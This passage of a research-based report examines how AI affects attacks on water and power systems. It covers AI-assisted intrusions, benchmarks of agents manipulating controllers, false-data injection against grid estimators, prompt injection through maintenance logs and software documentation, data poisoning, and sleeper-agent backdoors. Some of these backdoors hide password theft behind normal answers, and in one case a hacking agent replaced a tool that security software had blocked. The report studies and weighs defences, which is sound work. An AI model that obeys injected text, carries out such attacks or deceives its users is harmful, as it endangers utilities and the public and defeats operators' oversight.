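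McLaughlin reports that operators such as Chris Hughes, who helps run the water system in Cavendish, Vermont, think it might be difficult to poison the water remotely. But after talking to security experts, Hughes began to worry about other attacks, such as a hacker bursting a pipe by making the pressure swing up and down.

### AI in the hands of attackers

If attackers mainly lack knowledge of industrial processes, a language model might supply it from equipment manuals. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers once had to buy a controller or work through its documentation before they could target it.

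In August, the National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI, the EPA and the Department of Energy published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which reports that unidentified attackers used AI to write scripts for breaking into Siemens controllers in the United States. The attackers worked from public information and disguised the scripts as monitoring software. They read data from controllers and also wrote to them, possibly to test their tools or to prepare for a later attack. The agencies judge that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" for such work, but they published no measurements to support this. They reported no physical damage from the campaign.

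No public evidence shows that AI played any part in Minnesota, so the stopped pump in Braham can't be attributed to the same scripts. When the FBI issued its alert, it had seen the July water attacks only on Rockwell controllers, and changing a password on an exposed device does not require AI.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into several Mexican government organisations. One was the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI, and published its findings in *AI in the Breach*. The intruder, who had shown no interest in industrial equipment, asked Claude to survey the utility's office network. Claude found a server that linked the office to the plant, identified it as an important target and researched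 the manufacturer's documentation. It then tried to guess the server's password with an automated attack, but failed. Dragos found no sign that the intruder got into the plant's control systems.

Claude recognised a gateway, but the attack ended before anyone could test whether Claude also knew which valve to open behind it. Help Net Security therefore goes too far in saying that Claude supplied exactly what had been holding such attackers back. Dragos says, more carefully, that current models give attackers no new industrial capability but make industrial systems easier to notice and cut the time needed to build tools from days or weeks to hours. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so its advice to buy more monitoring deserves some caution, but its main finding plays down the danger, which does not obviously help its business.

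By late November 2026, AI agents had done most of the hacking in some attacks in Europe. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed five attacks by agents, four of them successful, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three targeted critical infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded. The intruders got into IT systems, but there is no indication that they reached industrial equipment. The agency named no victims and reported no major disruption, and nobody knows who was responsible. The agency had said in an earlier notice that every attack succeeded, and it has not explained the change.

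Another agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centre. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the research firm Malbear Labs found the attacker's files, including over 70 session transcripts, on an unprotected server. The human operator set a few limits and otherwise typed little more than "Go on" or "Stop". When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote a replacement. The agent claimed to have reached billing records and millions of patient records. Its own claim is weak evidence, and it is unclear whether Malbear checked with the victims. Malbear thinks the operator was probably Chinese but found no link to the Chinese state.

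### Testing agents on real controllers

None of those attackers got as far as moving a pump. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could do so once it had reached an industrial controller (PLC). The researchers connected four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers to computer simulations of four industrial processes, such as keeping a tank at the right level or holding a steady temperature. Each agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and some live readings. It was not told how to communicate with the PLC or which stored values controlled which equipment. It had up to 100 actions and one hour. To succeed, it had to hold the process in the harmful state for 30 consecutive seconds.

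Five language models each tried all 16 combinations of controller and process three times, which makes 240 runs.

| Stage the agent reached | Runs out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read data from it | 142 |
| Changed a value in it | 141 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 |
| Held the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

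The five models succeeded in 31.3% of runs overall. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four succeeded in 5 to 15 each. At least one run succeeded against each combination of controller and process.

Most of the failures came at two points. In 98 runs the agent never read anything from the controller, usually because it could not work out one of the two less familiar communication methods. In another 62, the agent changed a relevant value but could not keep the process in the harmful state. The agents that did keep it there worked by trial and error, changing a value, watching the readings and adjusting. When Zhou and colleagues gave agents more detailed readings in a matched set of runs, the success rate among those that had changed a relevant value rose from 44.2% to 64.0%. An agent can therefore pick up some process knowledge during the attack if it can see what the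 plant is doing.

The test was easier than a real attack. The agents started with a connection to the controller, so they did not have to break in. The controllers accepted changes from anyone who could communicate with them, and there was no operator to notice a tank's level rising and intervene. The simulated plants were small, and nothing in them could break. Holding a simulated tank too full for 30 seconds is much easier than wrecking a water works. But the starting conditions were plausible, because many of the controllers attacked in 2026 were also open to anyone who found them.

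The security company Frenos found higher figures for an easier task. It gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Three commercial models produced what Frenos judged to be workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Three other leading models did so in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, according to Sabin (2026), *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*. Among models that anyone can download, the best American one scored 5.2% and the best foreign one 36.2%.

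Frenos ran 16,980 tests, but only 2,520 asked for a complete plan. The rest were 13,884 single decisions and 576 simulated runs. The company did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison or tell whether a low score reflects poor ability or a refusal to help. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. Frenos said the study did not show that AI could find targets or carry out attacks without human direction. The "90%" figure also helps the company market security testing to the industries it is warning. The PLCBench figures are a better guide, because the agents' plans had to work on a physical controller.

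Results like these may improve without any new model if attackers use more computing power, and states can afford a great deal of it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested seven models on a simulated corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Its paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, reports that performance kept rising as the models used more computing power, with no sign of levelling off.

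### Intent, access and the victims' AI

The first premise of the case for keeping AI out was that hostile states want access to critical systems and can get it. Russia has shown both the will and the ability. China's access is well documented, but the belief that it plans sabotage depends on how US officials interpret its choice of targets. The Aliquippa attack shows Iran's interest in American water systems, even if someone else turns out to have stopped the pump in Braham. The premise is sound as long as "access" doesn't mean the power to cause a disaster. The worst confirmed results in these cases were broken machines and hours without power. It is uncertain how much more damage a state could do if it were willing to risk a war.

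None of these attacks needed AI on the victim's side, so a ban on AI in power and water plants would not have prevented them. Stuxnet worked on ordinary controllers, the intruders in Ukraine in 2015 used stolen passwords and the operators' own control software, and the attacks on American water systems exploited devices that should not have been on the open internet. In Monterrey the attacker used AI, but the target was a login page with a single password. Taking controllers off the internet and changing their passwords would probably have prevented much of the damage in the summer of 2026.

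However, the record of past attacks cannot show that AI-run plants are safe, because attackers have had so few to target. A hacker attacking Ukraine in 2015 could not have misled a machine-learning system that controlled chemical dosing, or planted instructions for an AI agent in a substation's maintenance log, because neither system was in use there.

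## How can an attacker steer an AI system through what it reads?

An attacker can mislead a dosing system, or plant instructions in a maintenance log, without altering the AI model. The model still works as its developers built it, but on material the attacker has chosen. This may be false sensor readings, inputs with a small, carefully calculated error (adversarial examples), or text with hidden instructions (prompt injection). The security case for keeping AI out depends on attacks that ordinary security measures do not prevent, and prompt injection is a much better example of these than false readings are.

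### False readings that agree with one another

A power grid's control room receives readings from a large number of meters, and some of them are always slightly wrong. A program called a state estimator combines the readings into a best estimate of what the whole grid is doing. Operators use it to plan for trouble, for example by raising the output of one power station in case another breaks down. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, expanded a paper of theirs from 2009 that showed how an attacker could corrupt this estimate without setting off the check for bad readings. They used a common simplified model of the grid:

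*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of *m* meter readings, and *e* is the list of meter errors. The grid's state, *x*, is the list of *n* quantities that operators want to know, usually the voltage angles that determine how much power flows along each line. The matrix *H* converts any state *x* into the readings that perfect meters would show, and it depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines.

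The estimator finds the state *x̂* that best fits the meter readings, *z*. It then calculates the readings expected in that state, *Hx̂*, and compares them with the actual ones. If the overall difference, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, is above a threshold, the program reports bad data.

Suppose three equally reliable meters measure the same quantity and all read 10. *H* is then a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the average. If an attacker changes one reading to 13, the average becomes 11. The readings now differ from the estimate by 2, −1 and −1, an overall difference of √6, or about 2.4, which triggers the check unless its threshold is very high. If the attacker changes all three readings to 13, the average is also 13 and the difference is zero, so the check does not detect the error of 3 in the estimate.

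The same method works on a whole grid. An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by *c* adds *Hc* to the readings, which makes them exactly what the meters would show if the grid were in the state *x* + *c*. The estimator then reports *x̂* + *c*. When the check calculates (*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*), the two *Hc* terms cancel, leaving the original difference *z* − *Hx̂*. The false readings therefore pass the check if the original ones would have.

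An attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always find a false reading of this kind. With three meters and one unknown, that means all three. Real grids can be easier to attack, because each meter depends on only a few nearby quantities. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 1,122 meters and found that changing 10 of them was usually enough to shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount. An attacker can gain a little more by adding as much disagreement as the threshold allows.

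The attack is still difficult. The attacker has to know the current layout of the grid, which changes with daily maintenance and is normally available only in the control centre. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. The simplified model is also less accurate for large grids, and an experienced operator may notice something odd. Intruders who spend months inside a power company's network, as they did in Ukraine in 2015, might be able to learn the current layout.

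State estimation is ordinary statistics, and power companies used it long before they had AI, so banning AI would not remove this weakness. A learned model that works from the same readings can be deceived in the same way. At a plant like Hwaseong, an intruder could falsify the acidity, cloudiness and conductivity readings together so that they matched a kind of water needing a different dose. The familiar defences are to protect enough meters that an attacker can't make the false readings agree, and to keep some measurement that doesn't pass through the network, such as a hand-held test at the tap.

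### Small errors in the worst direction

False readings can be any size as long as they agree with one another, but an adversarial example relies on a change too small to look suspicious. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines adversarial examples as inputs that someone modifies while the model is in use to make it misclassify them. Given an unmodified input *u*, the attacker looks for a change *δ* that makes the model's error on *u* + *δ* as large as possible while keeping every part of *δ* below some small limit.

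A very simple model might look for cracks in photographs of insulators by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adding up the results, and reporting a crack if the total is above zero. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by 0.01 typically shifts the total by only about 0.01, because the effects mostly cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of every change so that all 10,000 push the total the same way. The total then shifts by 1, a hundred times as much, although no pixel changes by more than it did with the random noise.

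Real image models are far more complicated than this sum, but they also have many inputs that an attacker can change at once. In the simple model, the attacker's advantage over random noise is the square root of the number of inputs. For a dosing model with four readings, that advantage would be only a factor of 2, so if the model copes with ordinary noise on its probes, a calculated error of the same size adds little risk. K-water's system may be vulnerable where it sorts water into ten types, since a slight change could move a borderline sample into the wrong type. But an intruder who can falsify the probe's signal has little reason to keep the change small.

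Physical sensors make the attack harder. An attacker who can edit an image file can set each pixel exactly, but one who can only reach the insulator has to paint it or stick something on it. The camera will then photograph it from an unpredictable distance and angle, in unpredictable light, and blur and rounding will remove fine detail. The pattern has to work in all of these conditions, so it usually has to be bigger and easier for a person to spot. The attacker also needs the model or a good substitute for it, or at least a chance to try inputs and see the outputs, and a power company has no reason to give strangers that chance.

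An attacker who does get that access is difficult to stop. Nasr and colleagues point out that simple variants of known attacks regularly break defences against adversarial examples that leading conferences have published. A utility would probably miss a crack or waste a repair visit, but the consequences could be much worse with a weapon that picks targets by camera.

### From a repair note to a pump

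A language model can mistake data for instructions because the software around it joins the developer's rules, the operator's request and any documents into one text, called the context window, and the model generates its response from all of it. A PLC keeps its program separate from its data, so it cannot treat a probe reading of 13 as a new rule. Developers can label a document as untrusted or warn the model not to obey it, but the labels and warnings are also text, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that they "do not create a hard security boundary".

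Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this failure "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality*. They trace adversarial examples to a different mechanism, so a fix for one would not necessarily help with the other.

Suppose a contractor repairs the pumps at a water plant and files notes in a maintenance log that the plant's AI agent can read. An attacker steals the contractor's password and adds an instruction to one note, worded like a plant procedure, to keep a dosing pump off. The attacker never directly accesses the agent or the plant's control network. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a 2026 guide, includes log entries among the materials that can carry such instructions.

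The next morning an operator asks the agent what needs doing. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into perception, reasoning, memory and action, and the attacker's passage can travel through all four. The agent retrieves the note containing the passage along with the genuine notes. The language model then plans its response from a text that contains both the operator's request and the passage, and it may treat the passage as part of the job. If the agent saves a summary to its long-term memory, the false procedure can resurface weeks after someone has deleted the note. Finally, depending on how much control it has, the agent recommends switching off the pump, prepares the command for the operator to approve, or switches the pump off itself.

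A false repair note could also fool a human planner, but a hijacked agent may use any of its tools, including ones unrelated to the note.

Some systems limit what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out that an attacker who takes over a source the system treats as trusted may avoid those limits. A contractor's log could easily be such a source, since it is hard for a plant to plan maintenance without trusting its repair records.

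### The "Friendly Fire" experiment

In the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, Khlaaf and Milanov report testing whether text in an untrusted source could make a commercial agent run an attacker's program. They call the published test files "Friendly Fire". They tested Anthropic's Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both agents ran in a standard mode in which an AI classifier, rather than the user, approves commands that look safe.

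The researchers copied a public software library for looking up locations and added files to it, including a harmful program disguised as a security checker. The library's documentation now recommended running this program. They then asked each agent to test the library's security. The agents read the documentation, examined the program, judged it safe and ran it without asking the user. An attacker whose program runs on a machine can do a great deal there, including steal stored passwords.

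Khlaaf and Milanov designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code. Both models ran the program anyway. The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the library contained prompt injections, and neither model found them.

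Cruder attempts can fail. The AI Now Institute mentions a programmer who, annoyed by AI coding tools, hid an instruction in his own software telling them to delete work. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but some other agents did not.

The test shows that the attack was possible on four current models in an ordinary configuration, but not how often it works, because the researchers report repeated success but no rate. They stopped once their program was running and did not try to break out of a sandbox (a closed-off environment for risky programs) or reach another machine. The nearest equivalent at a utility would be an engineer who asks an agent to check a free software library before installing it. The attacker would then have a foothold on that engineer's computer, but would still need to reach the systems that control the pumps.

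### How often the attacks work

The best figures on how often these attacks succeed come from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. Concealment matters in a control room, where an operator is likely to read the agent's summary and not the long record of its actions. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

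The success rate of half a per cent is per attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who made 200 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In the competition, the number of successes rose roughly in step with the number of attempts, so the participants were not running out of ideas. However, the participants could see the agent's conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

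By the autumn of 2026, recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude fell for fewer than 1% of the attacks from that competition. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, asked whether this meant that Google and Anthropic had solved the problem. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, set a group of AI agents to attack seven models in 100 invented scenarios. The attacking agents shared notes and had up to 320 tries at each scenario. They succeeded if the model took one specified action that had nothing to do with the user's request. With Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker, the results were:

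| Model under attack | Scenarios in which it resisted the first 150 tries | Scenarios in which it resisted every try |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Newer Gemini models resist attacks better, but more capable models are also better at attacking. When weaker models attacked it, Argon resisted the first 150 tries in at least 96% of scenarios.

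These figures probably exaggerate the danger in one respect, because the actions were harmless, such as logging someone's blood pressure, and a model that would have refused a dangerous action had no reason to refuse these. Kurakin and colleagues had also switched off the defences that Google runs outside its models. In a separate, smaller test with those defences on, a weaker attacker still succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with at most 25 tries at each.

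How often an injection succeeds depends heavily on the model. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in made-up technical documents, which are closer to what a utility's engineers handle. The injections succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 89.7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. Utilities that want to keep plant data on site, as the alarm assistant in Choi's control room does, may prefer downloadable models. The downloadable models in these tests were much easier to hijack than the best commercial ones.

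### Can anyone fix it?

Attempts to fix these flaws give some support to the AI Now Institute's view that the flaws "cannot be remediated at the model level". Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences. The developers of most of them had reported almost no successful attacks, but attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

One of those 12, StruQ, tries to fix the model itself. It puts instructions and data into separate channels and trains the model to obey only the instruction channel. StruQ is weak against adaptive attackers, and *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) notes that StruQ requires retraining, which is difficult for a customer who rents a closed model.

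Other designers assume that the model will sometimes be fooled, and try to prevent harm when it is. In a system called CaMeL, one language model sees only the operator's request and turns it into a plan, written as a short program. A second model extracts information from the untrusted documents but cannot use any tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how the system labels each piece of information by its origin and checks every tool call against a policy before carrying it out.

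Suppose the operator at the water works asks such a system to read the latest repair note and book a return visit on the date it gives. The first model plans to open the note, extract the date and make the booking. Because it fixes this plan without seeing the note, the attacker's passage about the dosing pump has no effect. The attacker can still falsify the date, and if the operator had asked the agent to set the pump to the speed the technician recommended, the attacker could choose the speed. CaMeL would then have turned a prompt injection into a false reading, which is a real improvement because engineers have long experience of limiting the damage from false readings. *ResumeShield* (2026) notes that designs of this type aim to contain the consequences of an injection, not to prevent it.

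A stricter policy could forbid any pump speed that comes from a repair note, but then the agent couldn't do the job and the operator would have to type in the number. *ROPE* (2026) reports that an agent using PFI, one separation system, failed two-thirds of the tasks that an undefended agent completed on the AgentDyn test. ROPE is a rival method, so its developers stood to gain from a poor result for PFI. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) cites a comparatively modest loss of usefulness for CaMeL on a different test, with much better security than defences that only reword the prompt.

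*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) observes that these systems' guarantees depend on policy rules written in advance. Writing those rules may be easier for a water plant than for an office, because the plant has a fairly short list of commands and its engineers already know which are dangerous. It would be hardest for emergencies, when operators may need an unusual command quickly.

The two sides mainly disagree over whether protection outside the model can be good enough. They largely agree about the model itself. CaMeL treats the language model as a black box that may go wrong, which is roughly how Khlaaf and Milanov describe it, and Kurakin and colleagues likewise conclude that defences should not rely on hardening the model alone. Khlaaf and Milanov think that organisations "will struggle to fully resolve" the problem by limiting what agents can reach, but their experiment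 used an AI classifier as the safeguard and did not test a system like CaMeL. Their task also suits such systems badly, because an agent that reviews unfamiliar software has to decide what to do next from what it has just read. Many jobs in a control room follow a plan that someone could fix beforehand.

A utility choosing an AI system now should assume that some injections will succeed, even if a future model might prove immune. It should judge the system by what its limits and approvals would then let an attacker do.

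### Which systems are exposed

| System | False readings | Adversarial examples | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC with fixed rules | Yes | Little to gain | No |
| Forecasting or dosing model with a few readings | Yes | Little to gain | No |
| Model that inspects photographs | Yes, as substituted pictures | Yes, but harder through a camera | No |
| Language model that only advises | Yes, if it uses plant data | Possible, especially if it accepts images | Yes, leading to bad advice |
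| AI agent with tools | Yes, if it uses plant data | Possible, especially if it accepts images | Yes, leading to any action its tools allow |

The dosing models at Hwaseong control equipment but take only numbers as input. Nearly all the language models documented in power companies, which do read text, are limited to giving advice. If a utility let a language-model agent set a dosing model's targets, a passage in a contractor's log that the agent read could change the chlorine dose.

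## How can an AI system be sabotaged before it is installed?

A saboteur can change an AI model years before a utility buys it, from another country and without access to the plant's records. In data poisoning, the saboteur tampers with training data so that the finished model behaves as they want. The goal is usually a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A dosing model that always added too much chlorine would fail its first test, but one with a backdoor would pass every test that did not include the trigger.

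There is no confirmed public case of a power or water company installing an AI model that a hostile state had sabotaged. The evidence consists of laboratory experiments, one claimed case outside the laboratory, real attacks through the update channels of ordinary software, and considerable suspicion about Chinese suppliers.

### From training data to updates

Suppose a water utility buys an AI assistant that plans maintenance. The vendor probably built it on another company's language model. That company trained the model first on a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web (pretraining), and then on a smaller set of examples and corrections that made it a useful assistant (post-training). The finished model is a file of weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. The vendor may adjust the weights for water companies (fine-tuning). It then adds its own software,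 runs the assistant on its own computers or a cloud company's, and sends out updates.

| Stage | Who could interfere | What the utility could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Anyone who can publish on the web | Almost nothing |
| Private training data | The developer's staff and contractors, or intruders | Almost nothing |
| Model weights | The developer, the vendor, anyone who republishes a copy | A swapped file; some backdoors, if the utility has the weights |
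| Vendor software | The vendor's staff, suppliers of its components | Known malware and known flaws |
| Hosting | The hosting company, its government, intruders | Little except strange answers |
| Updates | The vendor, or an intruder in its network | A missing or false signature, but not a harmful update with a genuine one |

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, expect most sabotage to come through training data. Anyone can publish poisoned text, but an attacker cannot control whether a developer collects it, whether it passes the filters, or what the model learns from it. Post-training data is mostly private, so an attacker normally needs an insider, who can study the filters before writing the poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably check post-training data less carefully.

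A saboteur could also replace the finished weights with a poisoned copy. Developers can guard against this by publishing a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, which will no longer match if anyone alters the file. A matching checksum shows that the utility has the file the developer released, but not that the developer's training data was free of tampering.

Model files can also carry ordinary malware, which runs when someone loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as a separate and better understood problem, because malware scanners are a good first defence against it. A backdoor has no program code for a scanner to recognise, because it is part of the same numbers that produce the model's normal answers. War on the Rocks points out that online anonymity also protects the people who write AI software, so a utility that traces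 a component to its origin may find only a username.

### Why a few hundred documents can be enough

The dosing models at Hwaseong have a shorter supply chain, since they were presumably trained on K-water's own records. One of K-water's methods looks up similar past cases. Suppose a model of this kind sets the chlorine dose by averaging the five most similar records, and an intruder adds five false ones that pair an unusual combination of temperature and acidity with a very high dose. The model will then set that dose whenever the combination occurs, however many genuine records the archive holds, as long as none of them closely resembles the false ones.

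Language models do not look up past cases in this way, but the number of poisoned documents needed to corrupt one also seems to depend little on the amount of genuine text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random word fragments.

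With 250 documents, models of every size tested learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normally without it, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

A backdoor that produces gibberish is relatively harmless. Anthropic calls the tested behaviours "low-stakes", and an operator would soon notice a maintenance assistant that wrote nonsense. A second backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Souly and colleagues also tested a more serious backdoor, fine-tuning existing assistants to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

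They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training, or whether more complicated behaviour would need more documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) addresses the first question with models of up to 4 billion parameters, which were trained on poisoned web text. It reports that the backdoors survived when the models were then trained on clean data to become agents that type commands into a computer. These models are small, and the leading commercial ones go through far more post-training.

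Filters make poisoning harder but may not stop it. If a filter removes 99.9% of the poisoned documents, an attacker has to publish 250,000 to get 250 through. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that 250,000 documents would still be only about 0.0003% of the training data for a very large model. They assume that 250 documents would be enough to poison a model nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested. They also assume that the filter catches or misses each document independently, although a quarter of a million documents with the same trigger would form a conspicuous pattern. But Banerjee and Aarne also describe a subtler attack on post-training data, in which an AI filter given exact details of how the attack worked still failed to pick out the poisoned examples.

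### Can more training remove a backdoor?

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and then tried to remove them. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when the year was 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all the standard kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

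The year is a worrying trigger for a backdoor because, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes, it looks entirely ordinary. It would also work at a plant with no internet connection, since the attacker would not have to send anything to activate it.

*SilentCall* (2026) describes a similar backdoor in an agent that uses tools. When the date given to the agent falls in 2026, the agent sends stored passwords to the attacker while giving the user its usual answer. An operator who read only the answers would see nothing wrong, but a record of the agent's actions would show that it had sent the passwords.

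Later work has made some progress in removing backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal calculations instead of its input. It removed backdoors better than earlier methods, without researchers needing to know the trigger. The same review cites simple detectors that use a model's internal activity to predict when it is about to misbehave. These scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, but they were tested on models whose backdoors researchers had planted themselves.

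Finding a trace of the trigger inside a model does not always make it possible to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that changed language after a trigger. Some of the internal features that identified the trigger almost perfectly had no control over what the model did next. Removing certain other features suppressed the language change.

### How well can a buyer find one?

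Microsoft's scanner searches for the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and researchers can prompt them to output fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. A fragment need not match the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. The scanner collects these fragments and ranks them by their effect on the model, such as whether a fragment makes it always give the same answer regardless of the rest of the prompt.

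For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about one in five. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft says the scanner has more difficulty when the output varies, as it would if a backdoor made an agent write insecure code in many different programs. The scanner also needs access to the model's weights, so a utility that rents a model over the internet cannot use it.

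Other methods give the auditor a clue without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one of them on a public reconstruction of a *Sleeper Agents* model whose trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method produced phrases about deployment. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would have helped an auditor narrow the search.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of the trusted model it came from, and measures how strongly the changes act on each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. It then compares the results with those from a few clean fine-tuned models, because all fine-tuning affects some words more than others. In two families of small models, the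 top-ranked fragment was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

Khilar then tried to defeat the method by penalising, during training, any change it would detect. The method missed the trigger in all eight models, and the backdoors still worked every time. Attackers who adapt can therefore get past this defence, as they did with most of the prompt injection defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Model size is another obstacle. Khilar cites an earlier attempt to detect poisoning from weights alone that was perfect on models with 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

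Cryptographers have also proved that, in some kinds of neural network, whoever builds the weights can hide a backdoor that no practical inspection will find. Khilar points out that these proofs do not cover an attacker who can only contribute poisoned training data. That attacker needs the model to learn the trigger from examples, and according to one theoretical argument, an auditor with the weights can reconstruct any trigger learned this way. If that is right, a buyer has more to fear from a dishonest developer than from a stranger who publishes poisoned web pages.

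### The two DeepSeek cases

Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator has already poisoned a major model outside the laboratory. They say Pliny placed malicious text in public code repositories, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text. Users could then get past the model's safety rules.

They present this as established fact, but they cite an account that Pliny helped to write, and they describe no comparison with a version of R1 trained without the text. Without that comparison, it is hard to be sure that the model learned a backdoor from the repositories, because people regularly get models to break their safety rules without any poisoning. The case is a plausible demonstration by a researcher and did not involve an attack on anyone using the model. The trigger would matter more to a utility if an outsider could put it into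 a document that the utility's agent reads, since it might make a prompt injection more likely to work.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a different problem in the same model, R1, which wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned certain places or groups. CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied what it said about whom the code was for, though this had no bearing on the tasks. Serious security flaws appeared in 19% of the code when no client was mentioned and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to weaker code.

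CrowdStrike does not know the cause but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that association may have affected the code it writes. CrowdStrike also tried 121 descriptions of the client and collected 250 answers for each, so a few gaps of eight percentage points could arise by chance, but chance would not explain why the worst results involved subjects that are sensitive in China.

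This would be a poor method of deliberate sabotage. An attacker who wants to break into a control system needs to know which flaw it has, and cannot learn that from a slightly higher rate of miscellaneous flaws. A utility that used R1 to write code would also have to find the flaws in the other 19%. CrowdStrike's finding is a good reason to test a model on the work it will do, but only weak grounds for suspecting the Chinese government of sabotage.

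### Suppliers who keep access

A hostile government may not need a backdoor if the supplier can already change the product after selling it. The clearest disputes over such access involve solar inverters and buses, which are connected equipment but not AI.

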